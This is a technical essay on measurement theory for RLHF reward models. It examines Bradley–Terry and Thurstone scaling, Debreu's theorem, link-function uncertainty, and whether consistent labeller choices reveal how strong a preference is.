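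Suppes and Zinnes conclude that computational convenience is the only basis for choosing among these formulas. They object to constants such as k because, if an unnecessary constant needs no psychological justification, it is hard to see why one should stop at one. The loss function for reward models avoids this problem by setting k to 1. This fixes the unit, so Bradley–Terry scores have a difference scale. If developers wrote the link function as σ(k × [r(A) − r(B)]) and left k open, the same labels would give an interval scale.

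### The dispersion as a unit

The discriminal dispersion does the same job in Case V, where all items share one dispersion d. If N is the cumulative normal curve, the choice probability is

P(A chosen over B) = N([S(A) − S(B)] / (√2 × d)).

Multiplying every scale value and d by 10 leaves the fraction unchanged, and so does adding 50 to every scale value. The scale worked out earlier for three answers, with values of 0, 0.69 and 2.09 and a dispersion of 1, is therefore equivalent to one with values of 50, 56.9 and 70.9 and a dispersion of 10. If analysts may choose the dispersion freely, Case V gives an interval scale. If they agree to set it to 1, only the added constant remains free and Case V gives a difference scale, even though the judges are the same. Taking exponentials of the scale values would then give a ratio scale, as it does for Bradley–Terry scores.

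The Case V counterpart of the multiplication condition is less simple. It requires the values of x that correspond to the proportions to add up, and one can check this only by converting each proportion with the normal curve. Data that satisfy one model usually violate the other, but only slightly, because the two models make very similar predictions.

### Unequal dispersions

Case III lets each item have its own dispersion, and the interval scale is then no longer guaranteed. Suppes and Zinnes show this with a counterexample of three items, which has two different solutions. (The variance is the square of the dispersion.)

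| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale value, first solution | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Variance, first solution | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Scale value, second solution | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Variance, second solution | 13/72 (0.18) | 203/72 (2.82) | 437/72 (6.07) |

Under Case III, x is the gap between two items divided by the square root of the sum of their variances. For B against A, the gap is 1 and the variances add up to 3 in both solutions, so x is 0.577. For C against B, x is 3/√5 in the first solution and 4/√8.89 in the second, which both equal 1.342. For C against A, x is 4/√4 in the first and 5/√6.25 in the second, which both equal 2. The choice probabilities are therefore 72%, 91% and 98% whichever solution is true.

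C lies three times as far above B as B lies above A in the first solution, and four times as far in the second. Changing the zero and unit would leave this ratio the same, so the scale is weaker than an interval scale. Suppes and Zinnes did not know exactly how much weaker it is in general.

For these three items one can work it out. Keep A at 1 and B at 2, and write g for the gap between B and C. The three equations then give

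variance of A = ½ × [3 + (g + 1)²/4 − 5g²/9],

variance of C = ½ × [(g + 1)²/4 + 5g²/9 − 3],

and the variance of B is 3 minus the variance of A. All three are positive as long as g lies between about 1.56 and 4.18. Near the bottom of this range judges would see C with hardly any fluctuation, and near the top they would see A that way. Perfect knowledge of the three choice probabilities therefore leaves the ratio of the gaps open by a factor of more than two and a half.

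The example is a weaker objection to Thurstone than it appears, because he required at least four items for Case III. Four items give as many equations as unknowns, which usually narrows the possible solutions to one or a few.

### Debreu's theorem

So far the link function has been known in advance, either as σ or as the normal curve. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that choice probabilities can determine a scale without any such assumption. He asked when items have utilities u such that

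P(A chosen over B) ≥ P(C chosen over D) exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D).

For utilities of this kind, the same increasing link function converts the utility gap between any two options into a choice probability, but the function's shape is not specified. Ryan (2015) gives a modern statement of the theorem in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, with two conditions that together guarantee that such utilities exist.

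For any four items, if A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A must beat C at least as often as B beats D. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak call this the quadruple condition in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958). It holds because if u(A) − u(B) is at least u(C) − u(D), adding u(B) − u(C) to both sides shows that u(A) − u(C) is at least u(B) − u(D).

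Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and C beats D 60% of the time, but A beats C only 55% of the time and B beats D 65% of the time. The first two figures require u(A) − u(C) to exceed u(B) − u(D), and the last two require the opposite. No scale fits these choices under any increasing link function, so one can reject the whole family of models without choosing a particular function. The condition restricts behaviour, and Ryan notes that recent experiments cast doubt on whether people's choices between lotteries have the structure it requires.

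The other condition, called solvability, requires a rich enough set of items. If A beats B 90% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, then for every percentage between 60 and 90 there must be an item that A beats exactly that often. Sums of money come close to meeting this condition because one can vary them in small steps. A prompt has so many possible answers that a suitable one may exist for nearly any percentage, but a dataset contains only a few of them. In their account of Debreu's result, Davidson and Marschak also list a third condition, that P(A chosen over C) varies continuously with P(A chosen over B) and P(B chosen over C). Ryan's version does not require this condition.

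These conditions determine the spacing between answers. Suppose an excellent answer Z beats a poor answer A 90% of the time, and let u(A) = 0 and u(Z) = 1. If Z beats another answer M exactly as often as M beats A, the two gaps are equal whatever the link function, so u(M) = 0.5. Midpoints found the same way between A and M and between M and Z lie at 0.25 and 0.75. Repeating this process can place any answer between A and Z as precisely as needed. Only the values of u(A) and u(Z) were chosen freely, so the utilities are unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, which makes the scale an interval scale.

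The link function can then be found from data. The full gap gives 90%. For half the gap, σ predicts that Z beats M 75% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 74%. Many thousands of judgements would be needed to tell these apart, but it is possible in principle.

The quadruple condition is necessary for a scale of this kind, but Ryan notes that it is not sufficient without solvability. With only a few items, the order of the choice probabilities may also fit a range of spacings. The two conditions together are sufficient, but solvability is not necessary. In Ryan's example, items lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the higher of any two wins with probability 75% plus a quarter of the gap. No choice probability falls between 50% and 75%, so solvability fails, but larger gaps still always go with higher probabilities.

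A small, carefully chosen set of items can also give an interval scale. Suppes and Zinnes describe a standard set in which neighbouring items are equally far apart, like a chemist's set of balance weights. For answers to a prompt, this would be a ladder on which each answer beats the one below it equally often. If the comparisons also satisfy the quadruple condition and a few other checks, the ladder has an interval scale, and one can place new answers between its rungs. Closer rungs give more precise positions.

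The method fails when people always make the same choice. Everyone prefers 6 cents to 5 cents, and everyone prefers thousands of dollars to nothing. If both choice probabilities are 1, the definition of u makes the two utility differences equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". They assumed that no item in the set ever wins every time, and left open how to revise the theory to drop this assumption. The same problem can arise at probabilities below 1. In another of Ryan's examples, choice probabilities rise with the gap until they reach 75%, then stay there. A beats B 55% of the time, but both beat C exactly 75% of the time. Their equal records against C would require u(A) = u(B), while the direct comparison requires u(A) > u(B). For reward models, pairs in which one response is obviously worse contribute little to the spacing of the scores, because labellers will agree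 about both a bad answer and a disastrous one, and their agreement does not show how far apart the two are.

### Equal differences or equal ratios

Debreu's theorem removes the assumption about the curve but still assumes that scores are compared by subtraction. Suppes and Zinnes remark that there is no intrinsic reason to express choice probabilities through differences between scores when ratios would do equally well. If we replace each score u with v = e^u, then u(A) − u(B) = log(v(A)/v(B)), so larger ratios go with higher choice probabilities just as larger differences did.

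Suppose B beats A at odds of 2 to 1, C beats B at 2 to 1 and C beats A at 4 to 1. The Bradley–Terry scores of A, B and C are 0, 0.69 and 1.39, so C is as far above B as B is above A. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2 and 4, so on that scale C is twice as far above B as B is above A. Each step doubles the odds, and the two steps appear as equal differences in the scores and as equal ratios in the exponentials.

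The choice between Bradley–Terry scores and their exponentials can change how policies compare on average. Suppose one policy always gives answer B, and another gives A half the time and C half the time. Both average 0.69 on the Bradley–Terry scores, but on the exponentials the first averages 2 and the second 2.5. A developer who maximised the average of the exponentials would train the model towards the mixed policy, while a developer who averaged Bradley–Terry scores from the same labels would be indifferent between the two. Even unlimited and perfectly consistent choice data would not resolve this disagreement.

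One could ask about differences directly, for instance whether C improves on B by more than B improves on A, but economists have long disputed whether such comparisons make sense. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) trace the idea's history in *Choice-based cardinal utility*. Vilfredo Pareto raised it in 1909 but dismissed such comparisons as too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange revived it in 1934 with a faulty proof, and Franz Alt supplied one of the first sound theorems two years later. Each comparison involves four items, or three if the two gaps share one. The theory takes these comparisons as basic observations rather than deriving them from simpler ones.

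Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed in 1955 to observe utility differences through trades. In their example, a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer may exchange the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, but not both. If she takes the waffle iron, then on this interpretation she values the change from toaster to waffle iron at least as much as the change from waxer to blender. Baccelli and Mongin defend this as real evidence from choice. They answer the objection that the situation is artificial by pointing out that standard lottery experiments are too.

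Comparisons of differences must satisfy their own conditions before numbers can represent them. The comparisons must be transitive, and any two differences must be comparable. If the difference between A and B is no larger than the difference between C and D, then the difference between A and C must be no larger than the difference between B and D. This is the quadruple condition with a judgement about differences in place of a choice probability. The set must also contain midpoints, and no difference may be infinitely larger than another. Suppes and Zinnes treat repeated choices as one interpretation of this theory, in which a higher choice probability stands for a larger difference.

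An ordinary ranking determines some of these comparisons. If A ranks above B and B above C, then the gap from A to C is larger than the gap from A to B on every scale that respects the ranking. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, shows that the comparisons determined by a ranking satisfy nearly all the usual conditions for a scale of differences. The exception is completeness, because a ranking leaves many pairs of gaps uncompared. For example, if A ranks above B and C above D, the four responses can be ordered in six ways. In two of these, one gap lies inside the other, so the ranking shows which is larger. In the other four, the gaps overlap only partly or not at all, and comparing them requires choice probabilities or direct questions about differences.

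Even a complete set of difference comparisons is consistent with exponential scores. If differences in u represent the comparisons, then ratios of e^u also represent them. For example, if labellers reliably judge that two steps are equal, the scores could be 0, 1 and 2, which have equal differences, or 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which have equal ratios.

### Cardinal relative to a form

Economists call a utility function cardinal if it is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Baccelli and Mongin call it absolutely cardinal if this uniqueness holds without qualification, and relatively cardinal if it holds only among functions that represent the observations in a stated format, such as "larger differences go with higher choice probabilities".

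The leading example comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choices between lotteries. If a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, a utility function u can be assigned to the prizes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, meaning the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. As long as lotteries are ranked this way, u is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. But a different averaging rule can represent the same preferences with different values. Suppose three prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, so that a fifty-fifty lottery between the worst and the best is as good as the middle prize. We could replace these utilities with 1, 2.72 and 7.39 (e raised to each utility) and rank lotteries by their probability-weighted geometric averages. The fifty-fifty lottery then has a value of √(1 × 7.39), or about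 2.72, which again matches the middle prize. The ranking of all lotteries stays the same, although the new values are not a linear transformation of the old ones.

Baccelli and Mongin conclude that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, utilities from choice probabilities and utilities from direct comparisons of differences are all only relatively cardinal. They do not consider this a failure, because a scale can represent differences in preference within its format even if another format exists, and a relatively cardinal function still satisfies a much stricter uniqueness condition than an ordinal function does. For instance, taking the square root of the scores would violate the difference format unless it preserved the order of all the gaps between them.

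Temperature is sometimes treated as having a more secure status than utility, but the example of mass suggests that the contrast is less sharp. Weighings can be represented by adding masses m or by multiplying values of e^m. Kilograms are preferable because they make other laws simpler. The pull of gravity on an object is proportional to m, so stating that law in terms of e^m would require a logarithm. Pairwise labels provide no additional law that would favour one scale for reward scores in this way.

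"Interval-scaled" is therefore an incomplete description of a reward model's scores unless the form of the model is also stated. A defensible claim is that labellers' choice probabilities are a single increasing function of the difference between scores, and that among scores with this property only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula also fixes the unit. Both claims are partly testable, since labellers might violate the quadruple condition or the multiplication condition. The use of differences is a convention that cannot be tested with labels, yet policy training relies on it whenever it averages scores. To justify that averaging, a developer needs other evidence, such as which mixtures of good and bad responses people would accept in place of a consistently mediocre one.

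## What survives when the link function is unknown

Debreu's theorem assumes a far richer set of items than the three or four answers a prompt might have. With so few items, different link functions can fit the same choice probabilities exactly and still space the items differently.

### Two curves for three items

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives an example in which the spacing changes a decision. Labellers choose the best of three items over the middle one 70% of the time, the middle over the worst 80%, and the best over the worst 90.3%. The logistic curve σ fits these figures with a gap of 0.847 between best and middle and 1.386 between middle and worst. The two gaps add up to 2.233, and σ(2.233) is 90.3%.

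A curve made of straight pieces fits just as well. For gaps up to 0.3, the choice probability is 0.5 plus the gap. Beyond 0.3, it rises by only 0.516 per unit. Gaps of 0.2 and 0.3 then give 70% and 80%, and their sum gives 0.8 + 0.516 × 0.2, which is again 90.3%. (The printed formula for this curve works only for positive gaps, but symmetry supplies the other half.)

Suppose a developer must choose between a policy that always gives the middle item and a mixed policy that gives the best item with probability p and the worst item otherwise. With the middle item at 0, the mixed policy's average score is 0.847p − 1.386(1 − p) on the logistic scale, which is positive only if p exceeds 62.1%. On the other scale the average is 0.2p − 0.3(1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds 60%. At p = 61% the averages are −0.024 and +0.005, so the mixed policy scores higher than the middle item only on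 the second scale. More labels for these three items would not settle the choice, because both curves already match all three probabilities.

The printed proof gives the best item a weight of 0.39 and the worst 0.61. These weights appear to be reversed, because with them the middle item wins on both scales. Swapping them makes the two scales disagree, as the proof requires, but the policy that scores higher on each scale is then the one the proof gives for the other scale.

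The two curves are similar, so the scales give different answers only when p is between 60% and 62.1%. The second gap is 1.64 times the first on one scale and 1.5 times on the other. Less similar curves can give different answers over a much wider range of p. Because 80% is more than 70%, every increasing link function makes the second gap larger than the first, but the data don't otherwise constrain their ratio. The gaps could be 1 and 1.01, or 1 and 100, and in each case some increasing curve passes through the three points. A policy that gives the best item 95% of the time beats the middle item with the first pair of gaps and loses to it with the second. A policy that gives the best item half the time or less loses on every scale, because the drop to the worst item is always larger than the rise to the best, which a ranking of the three items would not have established.

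In a companion example, labellers always choose the better item, so all three probabilities are 1. The link function is now known to be a step that jumps from 50% to 100% as soon as the gap is positive. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. A fifty-fifty mixture of best and worst averages −0.25 on the first scale and +0.25 on the second. Knowing the link function doesn't settle which scale is right, because the function is flat everywhere except at zero.

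For their positive results, Wang and colleagues therefore assume a known link function whose slope never falls below some positive number α. Their bound on the number of comparisons labellers must make grows as 1/α². The slope of the logistic curve is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.0066 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, so doubling the range of scores from 5 to 10 multiplies the 1/α² factor by about 20,000.

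### Where the normal and logistic curves part

The two link functions in common use are the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model and the normal curve of Thurstone's Case V. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), the fitted models are usually very similar. Given probabilities of 70% and 80% for the first two pairs, the normal curve predicts 91.4% for the third and the logistic curve predicts 90.3%. Telling these predictions apart at two standard errors would take roughly 3,000 repeated judgements of the third pair, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly. But the choice of curve hardly affects the decision between the two policies. The mixed policy needs to give the best item 61.6% of the time on the normal scale and 62.1% on the logistic scale.

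*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) treats a comparison as a contest in which the first item to score r points wins. This gives the Bradley–Terry model when r = 1 and approaches Thurstone's model as r grows, with other curves in between. When r = 2, the prediction for the third pair is 90.8%.

The curves no longer agree when choices are lopsided. The table below shows the gap that each curve assigns to a choice probability, scaled so that the gap for 75% is 1. It also includes two more extreme curves, a linear one that rises in a straight line until it reaches 100% and a Cauchy one that comes from a bell-shaped distribution in which very large fluctuations are common.

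| Choice probability | Linear | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.60 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 3.08 |
| 99% | 1.96 | 3.45 | 4.18 | 31.8 |
| 99.9% | 2.00 | 4.58 | 6.29 | 318 |

Close to 50%, the curves agree on the ratio of two gaps because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. Symmetry makes that stretch longer. If A beats B with probability P, then B beats A with probability 1 − P, so the curve bends in opposite directions for positive and negative gaps and does not bend at zero. Near zero, the gap is therefore roughly proportional to how far the choice probability exceeds 50%. The slope at zero differs between curves but cancels out of the ratio. For example, 60% is twice as far above 50% as 55% is, and all four curves make the gap at 60% between 2.00 and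 2.05 times the gap at 55%.

When one item beats another nearly 100% of the time, the gap between their scores depends on how quickly the link function levels off, which comparisons with win rates in the middle range do not reveal. The gap for a 99.9% win rate is 2.4 times the gap for 90% on the normal curve and 3.1 times on the logistic curve. Suppose the best item beats the middle one 99.9% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 90% of the time. A policy that gives the best item 27% of the time and the worst item otherwise has a higher average score than the middle item on the logistic scale, where the break-even rate is 24%, but a lower one on the normal scale, where it is 29%. Comparing best with worst directly could in principle show which curve is right, but the logistic curve predicts a win rate of 99.99% and the normal curve 99.9994%, so telling them apart would take about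 40,000 judgements.

Careless labelling also distorts the tails. If a labeller records the wrong answer 1% of the time, a true choice probability of 70% becomes 69.6%, and the logistic gap falls from 0.85 to 0.83. A true probability of 99.9% becomes 98.9%, and the gap falls from 6.9 to 4.5. A developer who fits the usual logistic curve to such labels will get the small gaps about right but badly understate the large ones.

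### What a few answers leave fixed

Even when the link function is unknown, choice probabilities still rank the gaps between answers by size, provided that the same strictly increasing function applies to every pair. For example, if four answers to one prompt are A, B, C and D, from worst to best, and the probability of choosing D over C is higher than that of choosing B over A, then the gap between C and D is larger than the gap between A and B.

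| Comparison | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| B over A | 60% |
| C over B | 65% |
| D over C | 70% |
| C over A | 74% |
| D over B | 81% |
| D over A | 87% |

The step from C to D is larger than the step from B to C, because 70% is more than 65%. It is smaller than the distance from A to C, because 70% is less than 74%. The distance from A to C is less than twice the step from B to C, because the step from A to B is smaller than the step from B to C. On every scale that fits, then, the step from C to D is between one and two times the step from B to C. With the logistic curve, the ratio is 1.37.

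A ranking of the four answers does not compare these two steps, while an interval scale would fix their ratio. Measurement theorists call this intermediate kind of scale an ordered metric scale. One may transform its numbers with any increasing function that keeps all the gaps in the same order. The table sets no upper limit on some ratios. For example, the step from B to C is larger than the step from A to B, but it could be larger by any factor.

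The order of the gaps settles some choices between policies. A fifty-fifty mixture of A and D has a lower average score than C on every scale, because C is further above A than D is above C. Two choice probabilities are enough to compare any fifty-fifty mixture of two answers with a third answer in this way. The order settles only some comparisons with unequal mixtures. A policy that gives D with probability p and B otherwise beats C on every scale if p is at least a half and loses on every scale if p is at most a third. Between those values, the result depends on the curve. In the example with three items, the doubtful range ran from 50% to 100%, so adding a fourth answer can narrow it a good deal.

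These conclusions require fairly precise data. Distinguishing 74% from 70% at two standard errors takes about 1,000 judgements of each pair.

They also require a shared curve, and choices can be orderly without one. In an example from Ryan's *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (2019), the higher of two items wins with probability ½ + ½h²(h − k), where h is the height of the higher item and k that of the lower. Take items at heights 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0. The first beats the second 56% of the time, and the third beats the fourth equally often. The quadruple condition then requires the first to beat the third as often as the second beats the fourth, but the actual figures are 75% and 83%. The higher item always wins more often than not, so the ranking is clear, but no scale of differences fits these probabilities.

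### Learning a policy without knowing the curve

If the answers are varied enough, the labels determine the scores up to a unit and a separate zero for each prompt, even when the link function is unknown. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) gives a short argument for this. Suppose two sets of scores put all the gaps in the same order. Then some increasing function m converts each gap on the first scale into the corresponding gap on the second. Gaps add up on both scales, so if three answers to a prompt have successive gaps of u and v, then m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If the data contain such triples for every gap u in the range and every sufficiently small v, m must multiply every gap by the same constant.

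The triples may come from different prompts, so no single prompt needs a continuous range of answers. This makes the condition much easier to meet than Debreu's solvability condition applied prompt by prompt. But the same curve must then hold for all prompts, and it will not if labellers judge poems less consistently than arithmetic.

The missing unit doesn't matter if the developer limits how far the policy may move from the reference model instead of fixing the penalty weight τ, because doubling every score then leaves the best policy unchanged.

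Kallus used simulated labels to test how assuming the wrong curve affects results. The simulated judges followed a mixture of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model, did well without a shift and worse as the shift grew. A method that estimated the curve along with the policy did best throughout. A small experiment with the language model Qwen3-0.6B, using labels simulated from a reward model's scores, showed a similar pattern with more noise.

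These results show that assuming the wrong curve can do harm, but the experiments used curves far from the logistic one. In the first experiment, a gap of 0.5 gave a choice probability of 88% without a shift. At the largest shift, the same gap gave 51% and a gap of 2 gave 94%. Judges with such a curve hardly notice moderate differences but are almost certain about larger ones. The experiments do not establish that human labellers behave like this.

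*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) needs no link function because it uses only the sign of the difference between two policies, not its size. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and generates batches of outputs from the old and new policies. A judge says which batch is better. After many such comparisons, the algorithm moves the policy in the random direction if the new version won the majority and in the opposite direction if it lost.

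The method still relies on averaging, but the judge has to do it. Zhang and Ying assume that the judge's choice depends on the difference between the two batches' average rewards, and they concede that people may not average large batches accurately. If each batch contains one item, majority voting can pick the policy with the lower average reward. In the example from Wang and colleagues, the policy that gives the best item 61% of the time beats the middle item in 0.61 × 70% + 0.39 × 20% = 50.5% of comparisons, so it wins the vote even though its average reward is lower on the logistic scale.

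One could instead make the win rate the goal. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models by measures defined directly from choice probabilities, including the average probability of beating the other models. This requires no link function, but the result depends on the opponents. The mixed policy beats the best item more often than the middle item does (34% versus 30%), but it beats the worst item less often (75% versus 80%). A developer who replaces scores with win rates therefore has to choose a set of opponents, and that choice can decide which policy ranks higher.

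### Whether good fit proves equal intervals

A good fit doesn't establish that a model's spacing is right. In the example with three items, two curves fit perfectly but disagree about the spacing. Some measures of fit are also very easy to satisfy, as the psychologist William Revelle warns in *Thurstone Case V scaling*, statistical software documentation from the Personality Project. Revelle generated 100 random rankings of five items, converted them into choice proportions and fitted a Case V scale to them. The fit was practically perfect.

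This happens because the index is one minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared proportions. With 100 random rankings, the proportions are typically within about 5 points of 50%. A scale that puts all five items at the same place predicts 50% for every pair. Its squared errors are about 0.0025, against squared proportions of about 0.25, so the index is about 0.99. A model can therefore score highly by predicting that nobody has a preference. Thurstone's consistency test is more demanding, but it also distinguished poorly between similar curves.

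A common measure of reward models is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen response has the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so even 100% accuracy would not determine their spacing. Kallus uses a measure that depends on the order of the gaps between scores. It takes one comparison that the first-listed response won and one that the first-listed response lost, and checks whether the first response's score minus the second's is larger in the comparison the first response won. With unlimited data, no scores pass this check more often than the true ones, and other scores match them only if they put the gaps in a compatible order. Because the measure does not depend on the shape of the curve, it cannot determine the ratios of gaps when there are only a few answers.

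Psychologists have argued over a very similar question in educational testing. Under the Rasch model, the log-odds that a person answers a test item correctly equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. *Paired comparisons with ties* notes that the Bradley–Terry model can take the same form, with a second response in place of the test item. In 2000, Joel Michell, a historian and philosopher of psychology, accused psychometricians of assuming that attributes such as ability are quantitative without ever testing this.

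Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied that researchers routinely test such models and often reject them. They granted that a test of fit can test the hypothesis that ability is quantitative only together with assumptions that the curve has a particular shape and that responses depend on a single attribute. If the model fails, any of these could be wrong. They argued that this is normal in science, where researchers always test hypotheses in groups.

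Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that good fit is weak evidence because merely ordinal attributes can produce it. Michell had built a set of attitude statements with only an ordinal structure, and people's responses fitted a model without random error almost perfectly. Michell inferred, without testing it, that the Rasch model would also fit such data, because it allows for error and is therefore less demanding. Michell also cited responses to items with a predetermined ordinal structure that did fit the Rasch model. Researchers also tend to discard test items that fit badly, which makes the fit of the rest less impressive.

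Michell's main objection is that psychometricians get "what they want most (measures) from what they know least (the shape of 'error')". If responses contained no random error, a correct answer would show only that the person's ability was at least equal to the item's difficulty. Everything beyond order, including the intervals, therefore comes from the assumed distribution of the errors.

The example in which every choice probability is 1 proves the first half of this argument for paired comparisons. The second half is too strong if it means that an unknown error distribution leaves only a ranking, because the gaps between the four answers above were partly ordered under every increasing curve. Michell allows for this by making an exception for data that satisfy cancellation conditions, which are consistency requirements on the order of the response probabilities, much like the quadruple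 condition for choices.

*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* sets out Michell's grades of evidence. The simplest cancellation condition supports only an ordering, the full set of conditions supports a quantitative attribute, and the full set together with logistic curves supports the Rasch model. Reward-model data can be graded in a similar way. Labellers' choices might support a consistent ranking of responses, a consistent ordering of the gaps between them, or the exact multiplication of odds that the Bradley–Terry model requires. A single fit statistic doesn't separate these three properties. Testing each one would show whether a model fits badly because it has the wrong link function, which a developer can replace, or because no scale of differences fits the data.

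Borsboom and Mellenbergh give cancellation a smaller role. They regard ability as something that exists independently of the test, so it could be quantitative even if the responses violated the conditions. For instance, a clever student might get an item wrong by seeing a more complicated answer than the examiner intended. Someone who believes that labellers have preference strengths which their choices reveal imperfectly can make the same defence. But it weakens the case for inferring those strengths from the scores, because the choices could then misrepresent them in ways that the model leaves out. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) later conceded that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce a measurement of this kind, but maintained that it could in principle.

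One part of the dispute is the Rasch paradox. Reducing error should improve measurement, yet removing it entirely would turn an interval scale into an ordinal one. Michell (2014) argues in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* that the paradox is genuine. Sijtsma and Emons argue in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox* that it disappears once we distinguish the formal model from ideas about how people respond and from the data they produce.

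That distinction helps with paired comparisons. If the labellers in the first example became ten times as consistent, every logistic gap would grow tenfold, and the ratio of the two gaps in the model would still be 1.64. But the middle item would then beat the best one only about once in 4,800 comparisons, and the worst would beat the middle one about once in a million. A dataset of ordinary size would contain almost none of these reversals, so the labels would show little more than the ranking.

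## Whether reliable choice means strong preference

The gaps between Bradley–Terry scores grow when labellers choose more consistently, even if they value the responses exactly as before. A scale can therefore have equal intervals and still not measure how much better one response is than another.

### Three meanings of a score gap

A score gap might measure how reliably people tell two responses apart, which is what choice probabilities measure. It might measure preference strength, meaning how much more someone values one response than the other. Or it might be a difference in the utilities that govern choices under risk, such as between a sure thing and a gamble.

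Suppose a labeller reads a poor, a good and an excellent answer to one prompt. The poor answer's faults are obvious but the excellent answer's merits are subtle, so the labeller chooses good over poor 99% of the time and excellent over good only 65% of the time. The labeller says the two improvements are equally large, and is indifferent between the good answer and a gamble with a 70% chance of the excellent answer and a 30% chance of the poor one. If the poor answer is placed at 0 and the excellent one at 1, the good answer lies at 0.88 on the logistic scale, at 0.5 according to the labeller's statement and at 0.7 according to the gamble. These values don't contradict each other, because choice frequencies, stated differences and gambles measure different things.

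The last two figures differ because the labeller dislikes risk. Economists once hoped that choices between gambles would still reveal preference strength. If someone prefers a fifty-fifty gamble between W and Z to one between X and Y, expected utility theory gives u(W) + u(Z) > u(X) + u(Y), which rearranges to u(W) − u(X) > u(Y) − u(Z). Baccelli and Mongin, following an argument that Luce and Howard Raiffa made in 1957, deny that this second inequality means W improves on X by more than Y improves on Z. The rearrangement is only algebra, and the theory's axioms concern how a person ranks gambles, not preference differences. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that, without further axioms, such utilities express attitudes to risk.

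The distinction between reliable choice and strong preference matters for reward models because a policy samples its responses at random. Ranking policies by average score treats each policy as a gamble over responses, whereas the labels record how reliably people choose one response over another. Developers usually connect the two by assuming that both reflect preference strength.

### From reliability to strength

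The inference from reliable choice to strong preference needs three premises:

1. Each response has a stable value for the labeller, and the differences between these values are the labeller's preference strengths.
2. On each occasion the labeller perceives the difference with some random error, and chooses whichever response seems better at that moment.
3. The error has the same distribution for every pair.

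If all three conditions hold and the analyst knows the shape of the error distribution, Thurstone's method turns choice proportions into distances that give the relative strengths of the preferences.

An experiment that Mosteller and Philip Nogee published in 1951 supports the idea of random error. *Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2013) describes one participant who repeatedly accepted or refused a bet with a two-thirds chance of winning a prize and a one-third chance of losing 5 cents. The prize varied, and each amount came up 14 times. The participant always refused when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. Between those amounts, acceptance rose steadily with the prize, passing 50% at about 10.6 cents. Here reliability does track the size of the difference. But the bets differed only in the prize, so they hardly test whether the error stays the same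 between different kinds of comparison.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which reliable choice does not mean strong preference. In one pair of responses, the only difference is an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously incorrect medical advice. Labellers would choose the better response almost every time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

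They also show how this could mislead a developer choosing between two language models. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B does better on two other prompts, by 0.2 units each. B wins on two of the three prompts, although A is better by 99.6 units in total. If the better response wins 99% of comparisons on each prompt, every Bradley–Terry gap is 4.6, and B leads by 9.2 to 4.6.

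The medical correction might have a much larger gap than the spelling correction, since "almost every time" covers a wide range and a rate of 99.99% would double the gap to 9.2. But at such rates the remaining errors are mostly misreadings and slips of the hand, which have little to do with importance. The medical correction could even have the smaller gap, because anyone can see a misspelt word, while noticing a wrong dose takes some knowledge. If 10% of labellers missed the wrong dose and 1% missed the misspelling, the medical gap would be 2.2, less than half the spelling gap.

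Direct comparisons between the two faulty answers would help a little if all the answers belonged to the same prompt. Suppose the correct answer beats the misspelt one, the misspelt one beats the dangerous one, and the correct answer beats the dangerous one, each 99% of the time. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of these comparisons puts the misspelt answer 3.9 points and the dangerous answer 7.8 points below the correct one. The dangerous answer falls further because the misspelt one now ranks between it and the correct answer, not because anyone has reported how bad it is. Labellers do not compare the two mistakes when they occur under different prompts.

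Butler and colleagues ran a real experiment close to the thought experiment with the spelling and medical pairs. They asked 138 people to make 100 choices between lotteries, one of which they later played out for money. Participants chose by moving a slider, whose distance from the centre showed how much better they thought their chosen lottery was. In some pairs, one lottery was plainly better. When the alternative to a 15% chance of £15 was a 15% chance of £16, 67 of 68 participants favoured the better lottery on average. When it was a 15% chance of £25, all 68 did. Participants' choices were almost identical in the two pairs, but the number who rated the better lottery "very much better" rose from 12 to 26, and the number who rated it only "slightly better" fell from 39 to 15.

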